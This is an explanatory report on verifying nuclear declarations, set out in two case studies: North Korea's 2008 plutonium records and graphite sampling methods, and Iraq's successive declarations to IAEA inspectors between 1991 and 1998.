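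Blix suggested in 1994 that the only way to learn how much plutonium North Korea had was for it to present the material for inspection, The Independent reported. It never did, and later production made the missing kilograms a smaller part of the total. By mid-2005 the whole stock, including plutonium still in fuel, was an estimated 40 to 55 kg, of which at most 10 kg dated from before 1992. Siegfried Hecker, a former director of Los Alamos, said in an interview for 38 North's *Estimating North Korea's Nuclear Stockpiles* (2021) that analysts could estimate North Korea's plutonium production quite accurately, but he meant the reactor's total output. In *IAEA Safeguards in North Korea* (2020), John Carlson, who had run Australia's safeguards office for 21 years, described the plutonium missing from the 1992 declaration only as "a quantity" that North Korea had failed to declare.

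## North Korea 2008: reactor records offered as proof

On 8 May 2008 North Korea handed over operating and production records for the 5-megawatt reactor at Yongbyon and for the plant that separated plutonium from its fuel. It had withheld this kind of evidence from the IAEA in the 1990s. Sung Kim, who ran the US State Department's Korea desk, brought the records back from Pyongyang in 314 volumes totaling 18,822 pages, according to Dawn's *N Korea takes important step to N disclosure*.

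After expelling the inspectors in 2002, North Korea restarted the reactor, reprocessed the fuel it had unloaded in 1994 and, in October 2006, tested a bomb. In talks with the United States, China, Russia, Japan and South Korea, it then agreed to shut down Yongbyon and provide a "complete and correct" declaration of its nuclear programmes by the end of 2007. In return it would get fuel oil and come off a US list of state sponsors of terrorism. In November 2007, North Korean officials told the United States that they had separated 30 kg of plutonium. Hecker (2008), in *Report of Visit to the Democratic People’s Republic of North Korea (DPRK)*, describes telling the North Koreans that his estimate was 40 to 50 kg, and that they would have to cooperate a great deal before anyone could verify the lower number.

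The Washington Times (2008) reported that Sung Kim thought the records looked like a complete set, though translating them would take weeks. In its *Update on the Six-Party Talks* (2008), the U.S. Department of State expected the records to go back to 1986 and cover "all three reprocessing campaigns", presumably those of 1990, 2003 and 2005. If so, the records still included only one campaign before 1992, a count that the IAEA's plutonium samples had contradicted.

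### The declared total

On 26 June, North Korea submitted the roughly 60-page declaration itself to China, which chaired the talks. The public learned its plutonium figures from newspapers quoting unnamed officials, and the figures differed. The Congressional Research Service's *North Korea’s Nuclear Weapons*, a report for the US Congress, cites press accounts of 37 kg. Global Security Newswire's *North Korea Declares 31 Kilograms of Plutonium* gives 30.8 kg. The fullest breakdown comes from a Japanese newspaper, reported in Daily NK's *26kg of plutonium used for product*.

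| Declared plutonium | kg |
|---|---|
| Used for weapons | 26 |
| Used in the 2006 test | 2 |
| Lost as waste | 2 |
| Total separated from fuel | about 31 |
| Still in fuel rods | 7.5 |
| Total produced | about 38.5 |

Most of the disagreement arises because some figures count only separated plutonium and others count total production. North Korea said it had separated 30.8 kg, and the 38.5 kg figure adds the plutonium still in the fuel. The 37 kg figure probably also refers to production, since the Washington Post had described it as what the reactor "produced" before the declaration arrived, according to Christian Today's *New doubts seen on N.Korean nuclear plan*.

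Both numbers were low. *North Korea's Plutonium Declaration* (Albright, Brannan and Shire, 2008) estimated that the reactor had produced 46 to 64 kg of plutonium, and that North Korea still held 28 to 50 kg in separated form after the test. The declared total production was well below the paper's production estimate. Subtracting the declared 2 kg for the test from 30.8 kg leaves 28.8 kg, just inside the range for separated plutonium. Part of the gap came from the last load of fuel, which workers were moving into a storage pond under US supervision. North Korea declared that this fuel contained 7.5 kg of plutonium, while Hecker expected 10 to 12 kg. The reactor had run into trouble before its shutdown, so the lower figure could be right, and analysing some of the rods would have shown whether it was.

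Albright told Global Security Newswire that the 2 kg of plutonium declared for the 2006 test was "the most puzzling thing in the entire declaration". Most estimates were 5 or 6 kg. A bomb with only 2 kg would be hard to build, but it would produce a small explosion, as the 2006 test did. A government hiding part of its stock would also do better to overstate the amount used than to understate it, because nobody can weigh plutonium after it has exploded.

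### Testing the records against one another

According to the Arms Control Association's *NK Delivers Plutonium Documentation*, the volumes contained daily operating logs, production notes and receipts. Different people at different plants write such records for different purposes, but the records result from the same physical events, so an analyst can use one set to calculate what another should contain.

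Inspectors can use the reactor's power log to estimate how much plutonium it made. *Verifying North Korea's Plutonium Production with Nuclear Archaeology* (de Troullioud de Lanversin and Kütt, 2021) calculates that the reactor would make 8.1 kg of plutonium in a year at a constant 25 megawatts of heat, or about 0.89 grams per megawatt-day. A log showing 20 megawatts for 300 days therefore implies about 5.3 kg. To hide 2 kg, an operator would have to remove about 2,250 megawatt-days from the log, equal to 90 days at full power.

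He would then have to alter other records to match. A reactor's heat output depends on how much coolant gas flows through it and how much the gas warms up, so the flow and temperature readings have to agree with the power log. The control-rod positions have to agree with it too. The number of fuel rods leaving the reactor has to equal the number entering the pond, and later the number entering the reprocessing plant. That plant uses nitric acid and organic solvents, so its chemical receipts should rise with the tonnage it processed. The plutonium it recovered, plus what it lost to waste and pipework, should equal the amount in the fuel as calculated from the power log.

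Outsiders had some independent information about the reactor. IAEA inspectors had watched it stand idle from 1994 to 2002, and US satellites had photographed it for over two decades. The images gave little operating detail but could show whether the reactor was running, and a forger would not know which days the United States had pictures of.

Forgery would still be possible. The 18,822 pages cover two plants and come to about four for each of the roughly 4,600 days the reactor operated before 2008. A government with trained staff could rewrite them in months. The safest fraud would keep every date, reduce every power reading by the same fraction, and adjust the temperatures to match. If the true plutonium total were 48 kg, cutting all the readings by a fifth would lower the declared total to about 38 kg. The reprocessing plant would have dissolved the same tonnage of fuel, so the rod counts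 and chemical receipts could stay the same and only the plutonium yields would need to change. Comparing one log with another would probably not expose this.

Physical samples could show whether the reactor had run at the higher power, because the fuel would then have had a higher burn-up, which would be reflected in the isotopes left in the waste. Hecker thought outsiders could reach high confidence in the plutonium total if North Korea let them analyse the waste and measure what was stuck in the process equipment. About 80 cubic metres of highly radioactive waste was still in the reprocessing plant when he visited.

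### The graphite isotope ratio method

The reactor's structure offered a check that hardly depended on the logs. In 1993 the physicist Steve Fetter proposed estimating a reactor's past production from changes neutrons cause in its permanent parts, an approach he called nuclear archaeology. PNNL turned the idea into a working technique for graphite reactors like Yongbyon's. *A Graphite Isotope Ratio Method Primer* (Gesh, 2004) explains the procedure.

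Some of a reactor's neutrons make plutonium in the fuel, and the graphite absorbs others. Operators replace the fuel but normally leave the graphite in place for the reactor's whole life. If analysts can find the graphite's fluence (the total number of neutrons that have passed through each square centimetre), they can work out how much plutonium the reactor has made.

Even very pure graphite contains impurities such as boron, at around one part in ten million. Natural boron is 19.9 per cent boron-10 and 80.1 per cent boron-11. Boron-10 readily absorbs neutrons and turns into other elements, while boron-11 hardly reacts, so the ratio of boron-11 to boron-10 starts at about 4 and rises as the reactor runs. Analysts don't need to know how much boron the graphite originally held, because the isotopes started in their natural proportion. In reactors with much higher exposure, the boron-10 runs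 out and analysts use titanium instead.

A machine enters the empty fuel channels and cuts out graphite plugs about 1 cm wide and 2 cm long. Laboratory staff clean the plugs' surfaces, because leaking fuel may have left uranium and plutonium on them and boron contamination is widespread. They then measure isotope ratios with a mass spectrometer. A computer model of one fuel channel and the surrounding graphite converts each ratio into the amount of plutonium made at that spot.

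The samples have to come from many positions because neutron exposure varies widely within the reactor. Kang (2011), in *Using the Graphite Isotope Ratio Method to Verify the DPRK's Plutonium-Production Declaration*, simulated the Yongbyon reactor and found that the boron ratio changed about fifteenfold between the middle and the ends of a single channel. But the changes are smooth because neutrons travel far in graphite, so analysts can fit a three-dimensional curve to the local results and add up the plutonium over the entire core.

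De Troullioud de Lanversin and Kütt give a shortcut for a first estimate at Yongbyon, where R is the ratio of boron-11 to boron-10 at an average position:

plutonium in kg = 31.96 × ln(R) − 44.97

Applied to the figures from 2008, it gives these ratios:

| Lifetime production | Plutonium, kg | Expected boron ratio |
|---|---|---|
| North Korea's declaration | 38.5 | 13.6 |
| Albright and colleagues, low estimate | 46 | 17.2 |
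| Albright and colleagues, high estimate | 64 | 30 |

The first two ratios differ by more than 25 per cent, and a good laboratory can measure such a ratio to within 1 or 2 per cent.

The accuracy of the final total is less certain, because the published figures cover different parts of the problem. De Troullioud de Lanversin and Kütt found that a 2 per cent error in the boron ratio would shift an estimate of 77 kg by less than 1 kg, but they left out errors in the reactor model and its assumed operation. Kang estimated a total of 42.84 kg from simulated ratios at 200 points, 1.1 per cent above the 42.39 kg in the simulation that generated them. This mainly tests the curve-fitting, because the ratios did not come from real graphite samples. The best practical evidence comes from Trawsfynydd, a power station in Wales, where PNNL analysed titanium from 90 positions without knowing the operator's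 figure. Gesh reports that the estimate matched that figure within its stated uncertainty. Yongbyon's total would be harder to estimate in one respect, because outsiders know less about the reactor's design. But even a 10 per cent error would be about 4 kg at the declared total, less than the gap between the declaration and Albright's low estimate.

Faking the result would also be difficult. Only neutrons change the ratios, so nobody can doctor the graphite with chemicals. North Korea could have replaced the blocks in the core and its surrounding reflector, about 600 tonnes of graphite, but samples from other permanent parts of the reactor might then show a longer exposure than the new blocks.

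The method gives the total plutonium produced over the reactor's lifetime, but can't show whether that plutonium ended up in a warhead, stayed in a waste tank or was sold abroad. It also can't date production. If the graphite had shown 46 kg, the undeclared 7.5 kg could have come from the disputed fuel of 1989 or from a later load. The method doesn't cover other reactors or uranium enrichment.

### Uranium on the papers

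The handover backfired on the question of enrichment. In June 2008 the Washington Post reported that US analysts had found traces of HEU on the pages. The findings were preliminary, according to the summary in Nautilus Institute's *NAPSNet Daily Report 23 June, 2008* (2008). One source said experts had ruled out Pakistan as the origin, but others said this was still in dispute. Pakistan was a possible origin because the sample centrifuges it had supplied to North Korea, machines that enrich uranium, could have been contaminated. The analysts did not know who had handled the papers or where.

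US scientists had already found enriched uranium once, on a piece of aluminium tubing that North Korea gave the United States in 2007 to show that it had not bought the metal for centrifuges.

There is fairly good public evidence for the report about the papers, but little official confirmation. The Congressional Research Service states the find as fact in one passage and attributes it to press reports in another. In January 2009 Stephen Hadley, the US national security adviser, said that some in the intelligence community were increasingly concerned about a covert enrichment programme, but he did not present the particles as evidence. Albright, whom officials had briefed, then told the Washington Post that there were "very few particles" on the papers and tubes together. He said the Defense Intelligence Agency was relying on a single particle, which it dated to about three and a half years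 earlier. Pakistan's equipment had arrived in the 1990s, so the agency argued that uranium that young must have come from North Korea. Energy Department analysts called the particle an outlier and thought Pakistani equipment could still explain the traces.

In Arms Control Wonk's *NORK HEU 3 1/2 Years Old?* (2009), the analyst Jeffrey Lewis doubted that anyone could date a particle so precisely. One method measures the thorium-230 that builds up as uranium-234 decays, much as inspectors had used americium to date North Korea's plutonium. But uranium-234 has a half-life of about 245,000 years, so only one atom in 100,000 decays in three and a half years. After that time, a grain of HEU three thousandths of a millimetre across would contain roughly 30,000 thorium atoms, and a grain one thousandth of a millimetre across would contain about 1,000. An instrument detects only some of these atoms.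 Lewis quoted the International Panel on Fissile Materials, an independent group of experts, which considered it extremely difficult or impossible to date small particles only a few years old.

In a letter included with its declaration, North Korea said that it had no HEU programme and would not have one. In November 2010 it showed Hecker a hall at Yongbyon that he estimated held 2,000 centrifuges, and said they were for making reactor fuel. The US director of national intelligence judged that North Korea could not have built the plant in the 20 months it claimed without extensive earlier work or outside help. North Korea was therefore very probably working on enrichment when it wrote the letter. This supports the suspicion raised by the particles, but it doesn't show where the particles came from.

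### The dispute over samples

On the day of the declaration, the State Department said it would take North Korea off the terrorism list only after the parties had agreed on a verification protocol and verification had begun. It wanted short-notice access to declared and suspect sites, interviews, more records, and samples of material and equipment. In July all six governments accepted general principles for verification. When US negotiators proposed detailed rules, North Korea objected to inspections at undeclared sites and to sampling.

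North Korea's stated reason was that it had earned its removal from the list by submitting the declaration, and that verification belonged to the final phase of disarmament. This argument had some basis. The October 2007 agreement, as quoted in the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations' *North Korea and Its Nuclear Program* (2008), promised US steps "in parallel with the DPRK's actions" and in that passage did not make them depend on verification. But after 1992 North Korea also had reason to fear sampling. Hecker learned in February 2008 that military and industrial officials were extremely unhappy about having given the Americans the aluminium tubing, and that no one would get into that factory again.

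The United States did not remove North Korea from the list in August, so North Korea stopped disabling Yongbyon. In September it had IAEA staff take their seals off the reprocessing plant. The US envoy, Christopher Hill, went to Pyongyang at the start of October. The State Department said afterwards that North Korea had agreed to let experts take samples out of the country and visit all declared sites, and undeclared ones by mutual consent. Albright welcomed the agreement because he understood it to include access to the graphite. The United States removed North Korea from the list on 11 October.

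The State Department said the terms were in a joint document and "certain other understandings". In *North Korea's Nuclear Weapons*, an earlier edition of the Congressional Research Service report, Nikitin (2012) describes the agreement as verbal and says North Korea then denied having accepted sampling. In December the six governments met to put the measures in writing but failed. Without samples, the 18,822 pages could be checked only against one another and against what foreign governments already knew.

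North Korea expelled the inspectors again in April 2009 and later announced that it had reprocessed all 8,000 rods in the storage pond by the end of August, so inspectors could no longer compare that fuel with the declared 7.5 kg of plutonium. The reactor's graphite could still be sampled, but North Korea ran the reactor again from 2013 to 2015 and from 2016 to 2018. De Troullioud de Lanversin and Kütt estimate that those two runs made another 25 kg, give or take 4 kg. Inspectors who sampled the graphite now would have to subtract that uncertain amount, and anything made since, before they could test the figure North Korea gave in 2008.

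## Iraq 1991–1998: declarations rewritten after each discovery

Before the Gulf War, IAEA inspectors visited Iraq about twice a year and could enter only four places, all at Tuwaitha, a nuclear research centre south of Baghdad with hundreds of buildings. The four were two research reactors, a store for fresh fuel and a small laboratory that made fuel. Richard Hooper, a statistician who took part in 15 of the later inspections, says in the PNNL interviews that every part of Iraq's secret weapons programme began at Tuwaitha. Physics Today reported in 1992 that Iraqi officials traced the decision to start the programme to 1981, when Israel bombed a reactor that France was building at Tuwaitha. Iraq then surrounded the site with an earth bank more than 30 metres high to hinder low-flying aircraft. The bank also hid much of the site from inspectors.

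Iraq even did secret work in places that inspectors visited. The inspectors came in April and November, so staff could use the buildings for undeclared work in between. Staff made a few kilograms of undeclared fuel, irradiated it in the safeguarded IRT-5000 reactor and separated five or six grams of plutonium in three reprocessing campaigns. The amount was less than a thousandth of the IAEA's significant quantity, but the work broke Iraq's safeguards agreement.

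In April 1991, Resolution 687 gave inspectors their exceptional powers and required Iraq to declare all its weapons-usable nuclear material and related plants within 15 days. Iraq kept revising its declaration for the next seven years.

### The sequence of declarations

Most of the dates come from three accounts: the IAEA's *Iraq's Non-Compliance with Its Safeguards Obligations* (1991); an article by Thorne (1992), a former member of the agency's Iraq team, in *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq*; and the IAEA's *The Implementation of United Nations Security Council Resolutions Relating to Iraq* (1996).

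| Date | What Iraq declared or admitted | What came before it |
|---|---|---|
| 18 April 1991 | Nothing to declare | The 15-day deadline in Resolution 687 |
| 27 April 1991 | Safeguarded nuclear material, 23 buildings at Tuwaitha and a uranium plant at Al Qaim | An IAEA letter asking Iraq to clarify its denial |
| 7 July 1991 | A secret enrichment programme, plutonium separation and nearly 400 tonnes of unreported uranium | Inspectors' photographs of trucks carrying enrichment equipment |
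| 14 July 1991 | Factories that had made the equipment | Inspections to check the previous week's declaration |
| 27 or 28 July 1991 | More nuclear material, and details of the plutonium work | A Security Council deadline set on 25 July |
| 14 and 21 October 1991 | Research on weapons, and a site at Al Atheer built partly for it | Documents that inspectors seized in September |
| May 1992 | A 72-page account that Iraq considered full, final and complete | A Security Council demand for such an account |
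| Late 1992 | A new version of about 100 pages | 24 comments from foreign experts |
| August to October 1995 | The aim of building a bomb, a crash programme to do so, and the main centrifuge site | Hussein Kamel's defection |
| 1 March 1996 | A draft full, final and complete declaration (FFCD) of more than 1,000 pages | An IAEA request for a document that could stand alone |
| 7 September 1996 | A final version of more than 1,600 pages | Two rounds of talks on the draft |
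| 25 March 1998 | A consolidated text on a computer disk, followed that spring by a summary of technical achievements | A further year of IAEA questions |

The sources differ on some details, but not on the order of events. Thorne writes that on 27 April Iraq admitted to nuclear material the IAEA had not known about. According to later IAEA reports, excerpted in the Federation of American Scientists' *IAEA and Iraqi Nuclear Weapons*, the list contained only material already under safeguards, so the new items were probably the buildings and the Al Qaim plant. The IAEA dates the last July list to the first day of an inspection that began on 27 July, while Thorne gives 28 July. Iraq recalled its 1992 account as 60 pages long, not 72, and dated a second draft of the FFCD to 22 June 1996, a day later than the IAEA did. The 1998 text was the last full revision. According to the IAEA, Iraq made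 no substantive change in December 2002 to its account of the years before 1991.

### Tarmiya and the magnets

The first inspection under the new powers began on 14 May 1991, led by Perricos. The Iraqis were fairly open about the safeguarded reactor fuel. They had moved the used fuel to pits on farmland during the bombing, and they took inspectors there to measure it. At Tuwaitha, however, someone had stripped the equipment from the buildings, wrecked some of them further after the air raids and scattered debris from elsewhere to cover the traces. Inspectors also found signs of burned records.

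The team then visited Tarmiya, a large complex where Iraq said it made electrical transformers. Thorne writes that the site had needed an enormous supply of electricity and had many identical distribution cabinets, neither of which fit this explanation. The inspectors had come to Iraq looking for centrifuges and did not know what Tarmiya was for, but they took photographs.

In Vienna, a veteran of the Manhattan Project sorted these photographs into two piles. Perricos recalls him explaining that one pile showed a big hall for enriching uranium to about 5 per cent, and the other a smaller hall for enriching it further. The veteran had seen the same arrangement at Oak Ridge, the wartime enrichment plant in Tennessee.

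The method was electromagnetic isotope separation, which uses machines called calutrons. A calutron turns a uranium compound into a beam of charged atoms and bends the beam with a magnet. The radius of an atom's path is

r = √(2mV/q) / B

where m is the atom's mass, q its charge, V the voltage that accelerates it and B the strength of the magnetic field. Uranium-238 is about 1.3 per cent heavier than uranium-235, so its path is about 0.6 per cent wider. In Iraq's larger calutrons the radius was 1.2 metres, and after half a circle the two isotopes landed about 15 millimetres apart, where separate pockets could catch them. Each machine processes very little uranium, so a plant needs rows of them, with huge magnets and a great deal of power. The United States had given up the method once it had a cheaper one. Thorne objects to calling it obsolete, because modern computers and accelerator technology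 could improve it greatly for a country that did not mind the cost.

Soon after the first team left Iraq, reconnaissance photographs showed Iraqis digging up large discs, which were magnets for calutrons, near Tuwaitha and taking them away. A second team, led by David Kay, went to look for them in June. At an army camp at Abu Ghraib, the guards kept the inspectors out for three days, and by then the equipment was gone. On 28 June the team arrived without warning at another camp, at Falluja. While the guards argued with them at the gate, two inspectors climbed a water tower and saw trucks leaving by a back exit. Two others followed the convoy by car and photographed nearly a hundred heavy vehicles, some with their loads only partly covered. Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots.

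Blix and two senior UN officials went to Baghdad to demand access and left on 4 July without a satisfactory answer. Three days later Iraq declared its enrichment programme but maintained that it had complied with the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The IAEA's Board of Governors found on 18 July that Iraq had not complied.

The photographs of the trucks proved that Iraq was hiding calutron parts, but calutrons can also separate isotopes of elements other than uranium. Iraqi staff had already used a similar excuse at Tuwaitha, telling inspectors that some large magnets were for physics experiments unrelated to uranium. At Tarmiya, swipe samples helped rule out a non-nuclear use. Jacques Baute, the former inspector who spoke of "dream conditions", says in the PNNL interviews that particles from the site showed that nuclear material had been used there, which made no sense in a purely electrical factory.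 He adds that such results forced Iraqi officials to admit what a plant was for. But Baute joined the inspections some months later and gives no date for the laboratory results. Iraq made its admission only nine days after the truck chase, so the photographs probably did more to prompt it.

Iraq's later account confirmed the veteran's reading of the photographs. One building at Tarmiya was for large calutrons that would have produced low enriched uranium, and another was for smaller ones that would have enriched it further. Iraq also revealed that it had planned a duplicate plant at Ash Sharqat. Much of the equipment lay buried in the desert, where Iraqi troops had tried to blow it up but found the magnets too thick to destroy.

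### The weapon documents

In July 1991 Iraq still denied any work on a bomb. Officials had begun collecting the most incriminating papers and moving them from place to place to hide them from inspectors. According to Baute, someone in Iraq revealed two of the temporary hiding places, and the IAEA found out in time for its inspectors to get there before officials moved the papers again.

The sixth inspection team entered the two buildings in central Baghdad in late September. On 23 September Iraqi officials took back most of the documents by force and kept them for about six hours. Iraq later said that its staff had used the time to catalogue the reports and remove those of Group 4, the weapon-design section of the nuclear programme code-named Petrochemical Project 3 (PC-3). The staff missed some of the Group 4 reports. From 24 to 28 September Iraqi guards held the team in a car park, in front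 of television cameras, because the inspectors would not give up what they had collected.

One of the documents was a progress report on an implosion weapon, which uses explosives to compress a core of HEU or plutonium. Group 4 had worked on a polonium-beryllium initiator, which supplies neutrons to start the chain reaction. The group had also calculated how the core would compress and begun work on detonation and firing systems. Iraq could claim that a uranium plant was for reactor fuel, but it had no civilian explanation for the initiator. On 14 October it admitted to weapons research, and a week later it admitted that Al Atheer, which it had described as a "materials" centre, was built partly to support that research.

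The report was less reliable about how much progress the designers had made, because they had written it for their superiors. Baute says that inspectors had to downgrade some of the achievements in the official reports when they eventually interviewed the staff. The staff had written that everything was under control when it was not.

Until September 1995, Iraq claimed that it had only studied what a bomb would require, and did not admit that it had meant to build one. This explains why sources seem to disagree about Al Atheer. Thorne dates Iraq's admission about the site to October 1991, whereas Baute (2004) writes in *Timeline Iraq* that Iraq denied that Al Atheer was a weapons centre until the summer of 1995. Iraq admitted to weapons research there in 1991 and to its purpose in 1995. The IAEA blew up the site's buildings in 1992, without waiting for the second admission.

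### Kamel's defection

Iraq sent spokesmen to answer technical questions instead of the people who had done the work. Baute says these men had been briefed but did not really understand the subject, so they added contradictions of their own. Hooper remembers a centrifuge design that some of the world's best specialists could not make sense of. Iraq took two years to produce the engineer who knew it, and he cleared up the problem in five minutes. Hooper thinks direct access to the centrifuge staff could have cut four years of inquiry to four months.

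Some contradictions had causes other than lies or badly briefed spokesmen. Inspectors long refused to believe that two Iraqi teams with closely related tasks had never worked together. When the inspectors finally put both teams at one table, they saw that the teams hated each other, and Baute concluded that the story was true.

In August 1995 General Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, who had supervised the weapons programmes, fled to Jordan. On 20 August Iraq handed visiting inspectors a large cache of documents from Haider House Farm, saying that Kamel had ordered his staff to hide them. The inspectors did not interview Kamel until two days later, in Amman, so Iraq released the documents more from fear of what he might reveal than because of anything he had revealed.

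UNSCOM's *Note for the File* records the interview. UNSCOM was the UN commission that dealt with Iraq's chemical, biological and missile programmes and helped the IAEA with the nuclear one. Kamel confirmed that Iraq's main centrifuge centre had been at Rashdiya, although Iraqi officials had always said the work took place at Tuwaitha. Asked why they had lied, he said the strategy was to hide the sites. But he denied the most alarming part of Iraq's new account, a crash programme to make a bomb out of reactor fuel. He said Iraq had decided to use the French-supplied part of the fuel, but its centrifuges had not been ready. He also mocked the claim that he was responsible for the secrecy and the hidden documents. Both sides had an interest in blaming each other, so the original papers were better evidence than either side's account.

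The interviewers also showed Kamel a document they had received by fax that April. He called it a forgery, and the IAEA's team leader, Maurizio Zifferero, said the agency had concluded the same. Inspectors need to check a supposed leak from inside a secret programme as carefully as they check a declaration.

### The crash programme

Iraq said it had launched the crash programme in August or September 1990, just after it invaded Kuwait. The plan was to dissolve the fresh and used fuel for its two research reactors, which was under IAEA safeguards, and recover the highly enriched uranium (HEU). Some of this fuel was 93 per cent uranium-235 and some was 80 per cent. Engineers would then enrich part of the HEU further in a specially built cascade of 50 centrifuges and turn the result into metal. The IAEA calculated that, if everything had worked, Iraq could have had enough HEU for one low-yield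 device by the end of 1991. Iraqi scientists said they could not have assembled the device before the end of 1992.

There is stronger evidence that Iraq planned the crash programme than that it made progress on it. Inspectors found no sign of practical progress on the 50-machine cascade, and the bombing of Tuwaitha in January 1991 destroyed the equipment for processing the fuel. *Iraq's Programs to Make Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium*, an assessment by the Institute for Science and International Security, nevertheless treats the programme as one of the most startling discoveries of the period.

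Inspectors accounted for Iraq's reactor fuel in May 1991 and found all of it intact. But Blix told the Security Council in October 1995 that Iraq had left the fuel alone because the air raids stopped its plan to put the uranium in a bomb, not out of respect for its legal commitments. Accounting can show that material is still there on the day of an inspection, but not what a government intends to do with it.

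The plan also suggests that Iraq's own enrichment was far behind schedule, because a country with a working enrichment plant would have had little reason to divert fuel that inspectors counted twice a year. Iraq had intended to build a small arsenal, starting with one device in 1991. By January of that year, the electromagnetic plant was still years from completion, and engineers were testing centrifuges one at a time.

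### Understated centrifuge work

The documents from the farm also contradicted Iraq's statements about centrifuges. A centrifuge spins uranium gas so fast that the heavier isotope collects near the wall. A longer rotor separates more, but it has to pass through speeds at which it vibrates violently, so engineers build long rotors in sections joined by flexible bellows. Iraq had said that its interest in such machines never went beyond calculating their efficiency, but drawings in the cache showed that it had gone further.

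In September 1995 Iraqi officials told inspectors that they had never tried to buy anything for the long machine. The following month they admitted that they had sought the technology for making bellows and had received three samples from a foreign consultant. Two years later they still described the effort as spare-time work that had achieved little. That may be true, since no one found a working long machine. But officials had conceded each point only after inspectors had seen evidence of it, so there was little reason to trust what they said about the remaining points.

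The archive also helped inspectors find omissions, because PC-3 had issued its 1,572 technical reports in a series and they could tell when one was missing. Baute says that once his team understood how Iraq filed its papers, it could persuade officials that they had to hand over the missing originals. Iraq's National Monitoring Directorate reported in *Iraq's fullfillment of the obligations under section C of UNSCR 687* (1997) that less than 0.2 per cent of the series, or about three reports, was missing.

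Iraq did not give inspectors one report they requested, a study of whether Al Atheer could pass as a materials centre. Instead, it offered a brochure it had printed for the deception and said the brochure summarised the study accurately. Inspectors also remained convinced that the Rashdiya centrifuge group had produced many more documents than Iraq had supplied.

### Serial numbers and suppliers

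Baute describes another check, which did not depend on Iraqi paperwork. Whenever inspectors found a machine that could serve a nuclear programme, they recorded its model and serial number. The IAEA then asked the manufacturer or trader, through its government, when it had sold the machine and what else it had sent to Iraq. If inspectors had found one machine and the maker had sold five, they went back and asked where the other four were.

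Inspectors who asked a machine's manufacturer how many it had supplied got a total that did not depend on Iraq's declaration, because Iraq could hide machines but could not alter the manufacturer's order records. Iraq could still claim that a missing machine had been destroyed in an air raid, and inspectors would then ask to see the wreckage.

A search for orders from Iraq could miss purchases made through an intermediary. *Case Studies of Illicit Procurement Networks* gives an example from the eighth inspection, in November 1991. A large foundry in western Europe had made six iron pieces for an Iraqi state company. At about the same time, another European company had ordered 28 pieces from the same foundry. Six of these were identical to the Iraqi company's pieces, and twelve were halves of the same design. The pieces were for the magnets of the large calutrons at Tarmiya. The Iraqi company's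 order accounted for only six of them, but adding the intermediary's order, with two halves counted as one piece, brought the total to 18.

Suppliers did not always want to help. In 1991 the IAEA decided to publish the names of companies whose equipment it had found in Iraq, though much of that equipment had not required an export licence. Hooper remembers angry company representatives and diplomats coming to Vienna. He thinks the decision was right and made governments more willing to help later.

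Inspectors could also match materials. Sanctions had stopped a machine for winding carbon-fibre centrifuge rotors on its way to Iraq, and an Austrian company had then bought it cheaply. Inspectors found the machine in a warehouse a few kilometres from IAEA headquarters, and resin from it matched resin on rotors they had confiscated in Iraq. The agency took from May 1994 to November 1995 to trace another winding machine, which had travelled from Switzerland through Singapore to Jordan.

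The method works best for things a country has to import. Iraq shopped widely abroad for centrifuge parts and left a trail that, in Baute's opinion, anyone reading open sources in the late 1980s could have noticed. It built its electromagnetic programme almost entirely at home, apart from items such as the magnet iron, so foreign companies' order books contained much less evidence of it.

In 1997 the IAEA extended the count to equipment that Iraq said it had destroyed. Inspectors dug up burial sites and compared what they found with Iraq's declaration. The UN's *Note du Secrétaire général* (1997), which contains the agency's October report to the Security Council, gives the results. At two sites south of Lake Tharthar, the number and type of items seemed to agree with the declaration, although many expensive valves that could have served in a centrifuge cascade were almost as good as new.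 A pit at Tuwaitha held far less than Iraq had declared, but Iraqi staff widened the search and found many of the missing items nearby. At a liquid-nitrogen plant, inspectors unearthed a few calutron parts that Iraq had not declared.

### From "full, final and complete" to a "coherent picture"

In August 1991 the Security Council demanded a "full, final and complete" disclosure. Baute considers this impossible in principle because nobody can know every detail of a programme that employed thousands of people over a decade. Many of the details also do not matter. In 1997 the IAEA told the Council that it had instead arrived at a "technically coherent picture" of Iraq's programme.

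Inspectors built this picture by comparing Iraq's declaration with what they had found on the ground and what suppliers and governments had told them. They asked Iraq about any contradiction or investigated it in the next inspection, then compared everything again. The picture was coherent once the remaining information from all these sources agreed and each stage of the programme fitted the next.

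According to a UN report on the fourth inspection, in the summer of 1991, the team visited the heavy workshops and worked out how many calutron parts they could have made. The result matched the quantity Iraq had declared. The team also found that Iraq's output of uranium tetrachloride, the calutrons' raw material, would roughly have met Tarmiya's needs at full capacity. If the workshops could have made twice as many parts as Iraq admitted to, inspectors would have had to ask where the rest had gone.

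A coherent picture can still be incomplete, because a separate programme with its own workshops, staff and uranium would have left no gap in the one that inspectors knew about. The IAEA acknowledged that it might have missed duplicate facilities or unconnected activities. It also warned that some uncertainty is unavoidable when inspectors try to prove that easily concealed things do not exist, and it left governments to decide how much uncertainty they could accept.

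*Letter dated 7 October 1998 from the Secretary-General* (Annan, 1998) forwarded a further IAEA report to the Council. By then the agency saw no significant discrepancy between its own picture of the nuclear programme and Iraq's FFCD. It had found no sign that Iraq had made a nuclear weapon, produced more than a few grams of weapons-usable material, or kept any practical means of producing more. The agency still wanted documents showing how far the weapon and centrifuge designs had got, the identity of a foreigner who had allegedly offered help, and proof of when and how Iraq had given up the programme.

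Iraq said that it had abandoned its nuclear weapons programme in April 1991, and it produced 66 government decrees that gave the old departments new tasks. But it went on hiding the programme's documents and equipment until at least August 1995, which the IAEA considered inconsistent with having abandoned it. A government might also hide the remains of an abandoned programme out of embarrassment or fear of punishment, and from the outside this looks much the same as saving them for later.

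### Iraq's complaint

Iraq argued that the IAEA would never stop asking questions. In June 1996 General Amer Rashid, the oil minister and Iraq's chief negotiator on technical matters, complained to Blix that the agency was spending its time on "less significant details". The National Monitoring Directorate made the complaint most fully in a September 1997 paper.

By the Directorate's account, Iraq submitted the final FFCD on 7 September 1996 and heard nothing for four months. The IAEA then sent 71 questions in three batches, on 13 January, 5 February and 12 February 1997, and Iraq answered them in 30 pages on 26 February. In April the agency told the Security Council that it was still evaluating the reply. More questions followed in the summer, and Iraq sent 27 letters between 4 August and 24 September. The Directorate accused the IAEA of timing its requests so that something would always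 be pending when the Council held its six-monthly review. Pending requests mattered to Iraq because the trade embargo would end only when both the IAEA and UNSCOM reported that Iraq had met its obligations.

The complaint also pointed out that the FFCD covered events more than five years old and had to be written largely from memory, because the IAEA had taken the programme's technical reports out of the country. Mistakes were to be expected, and each one could lead to another question.

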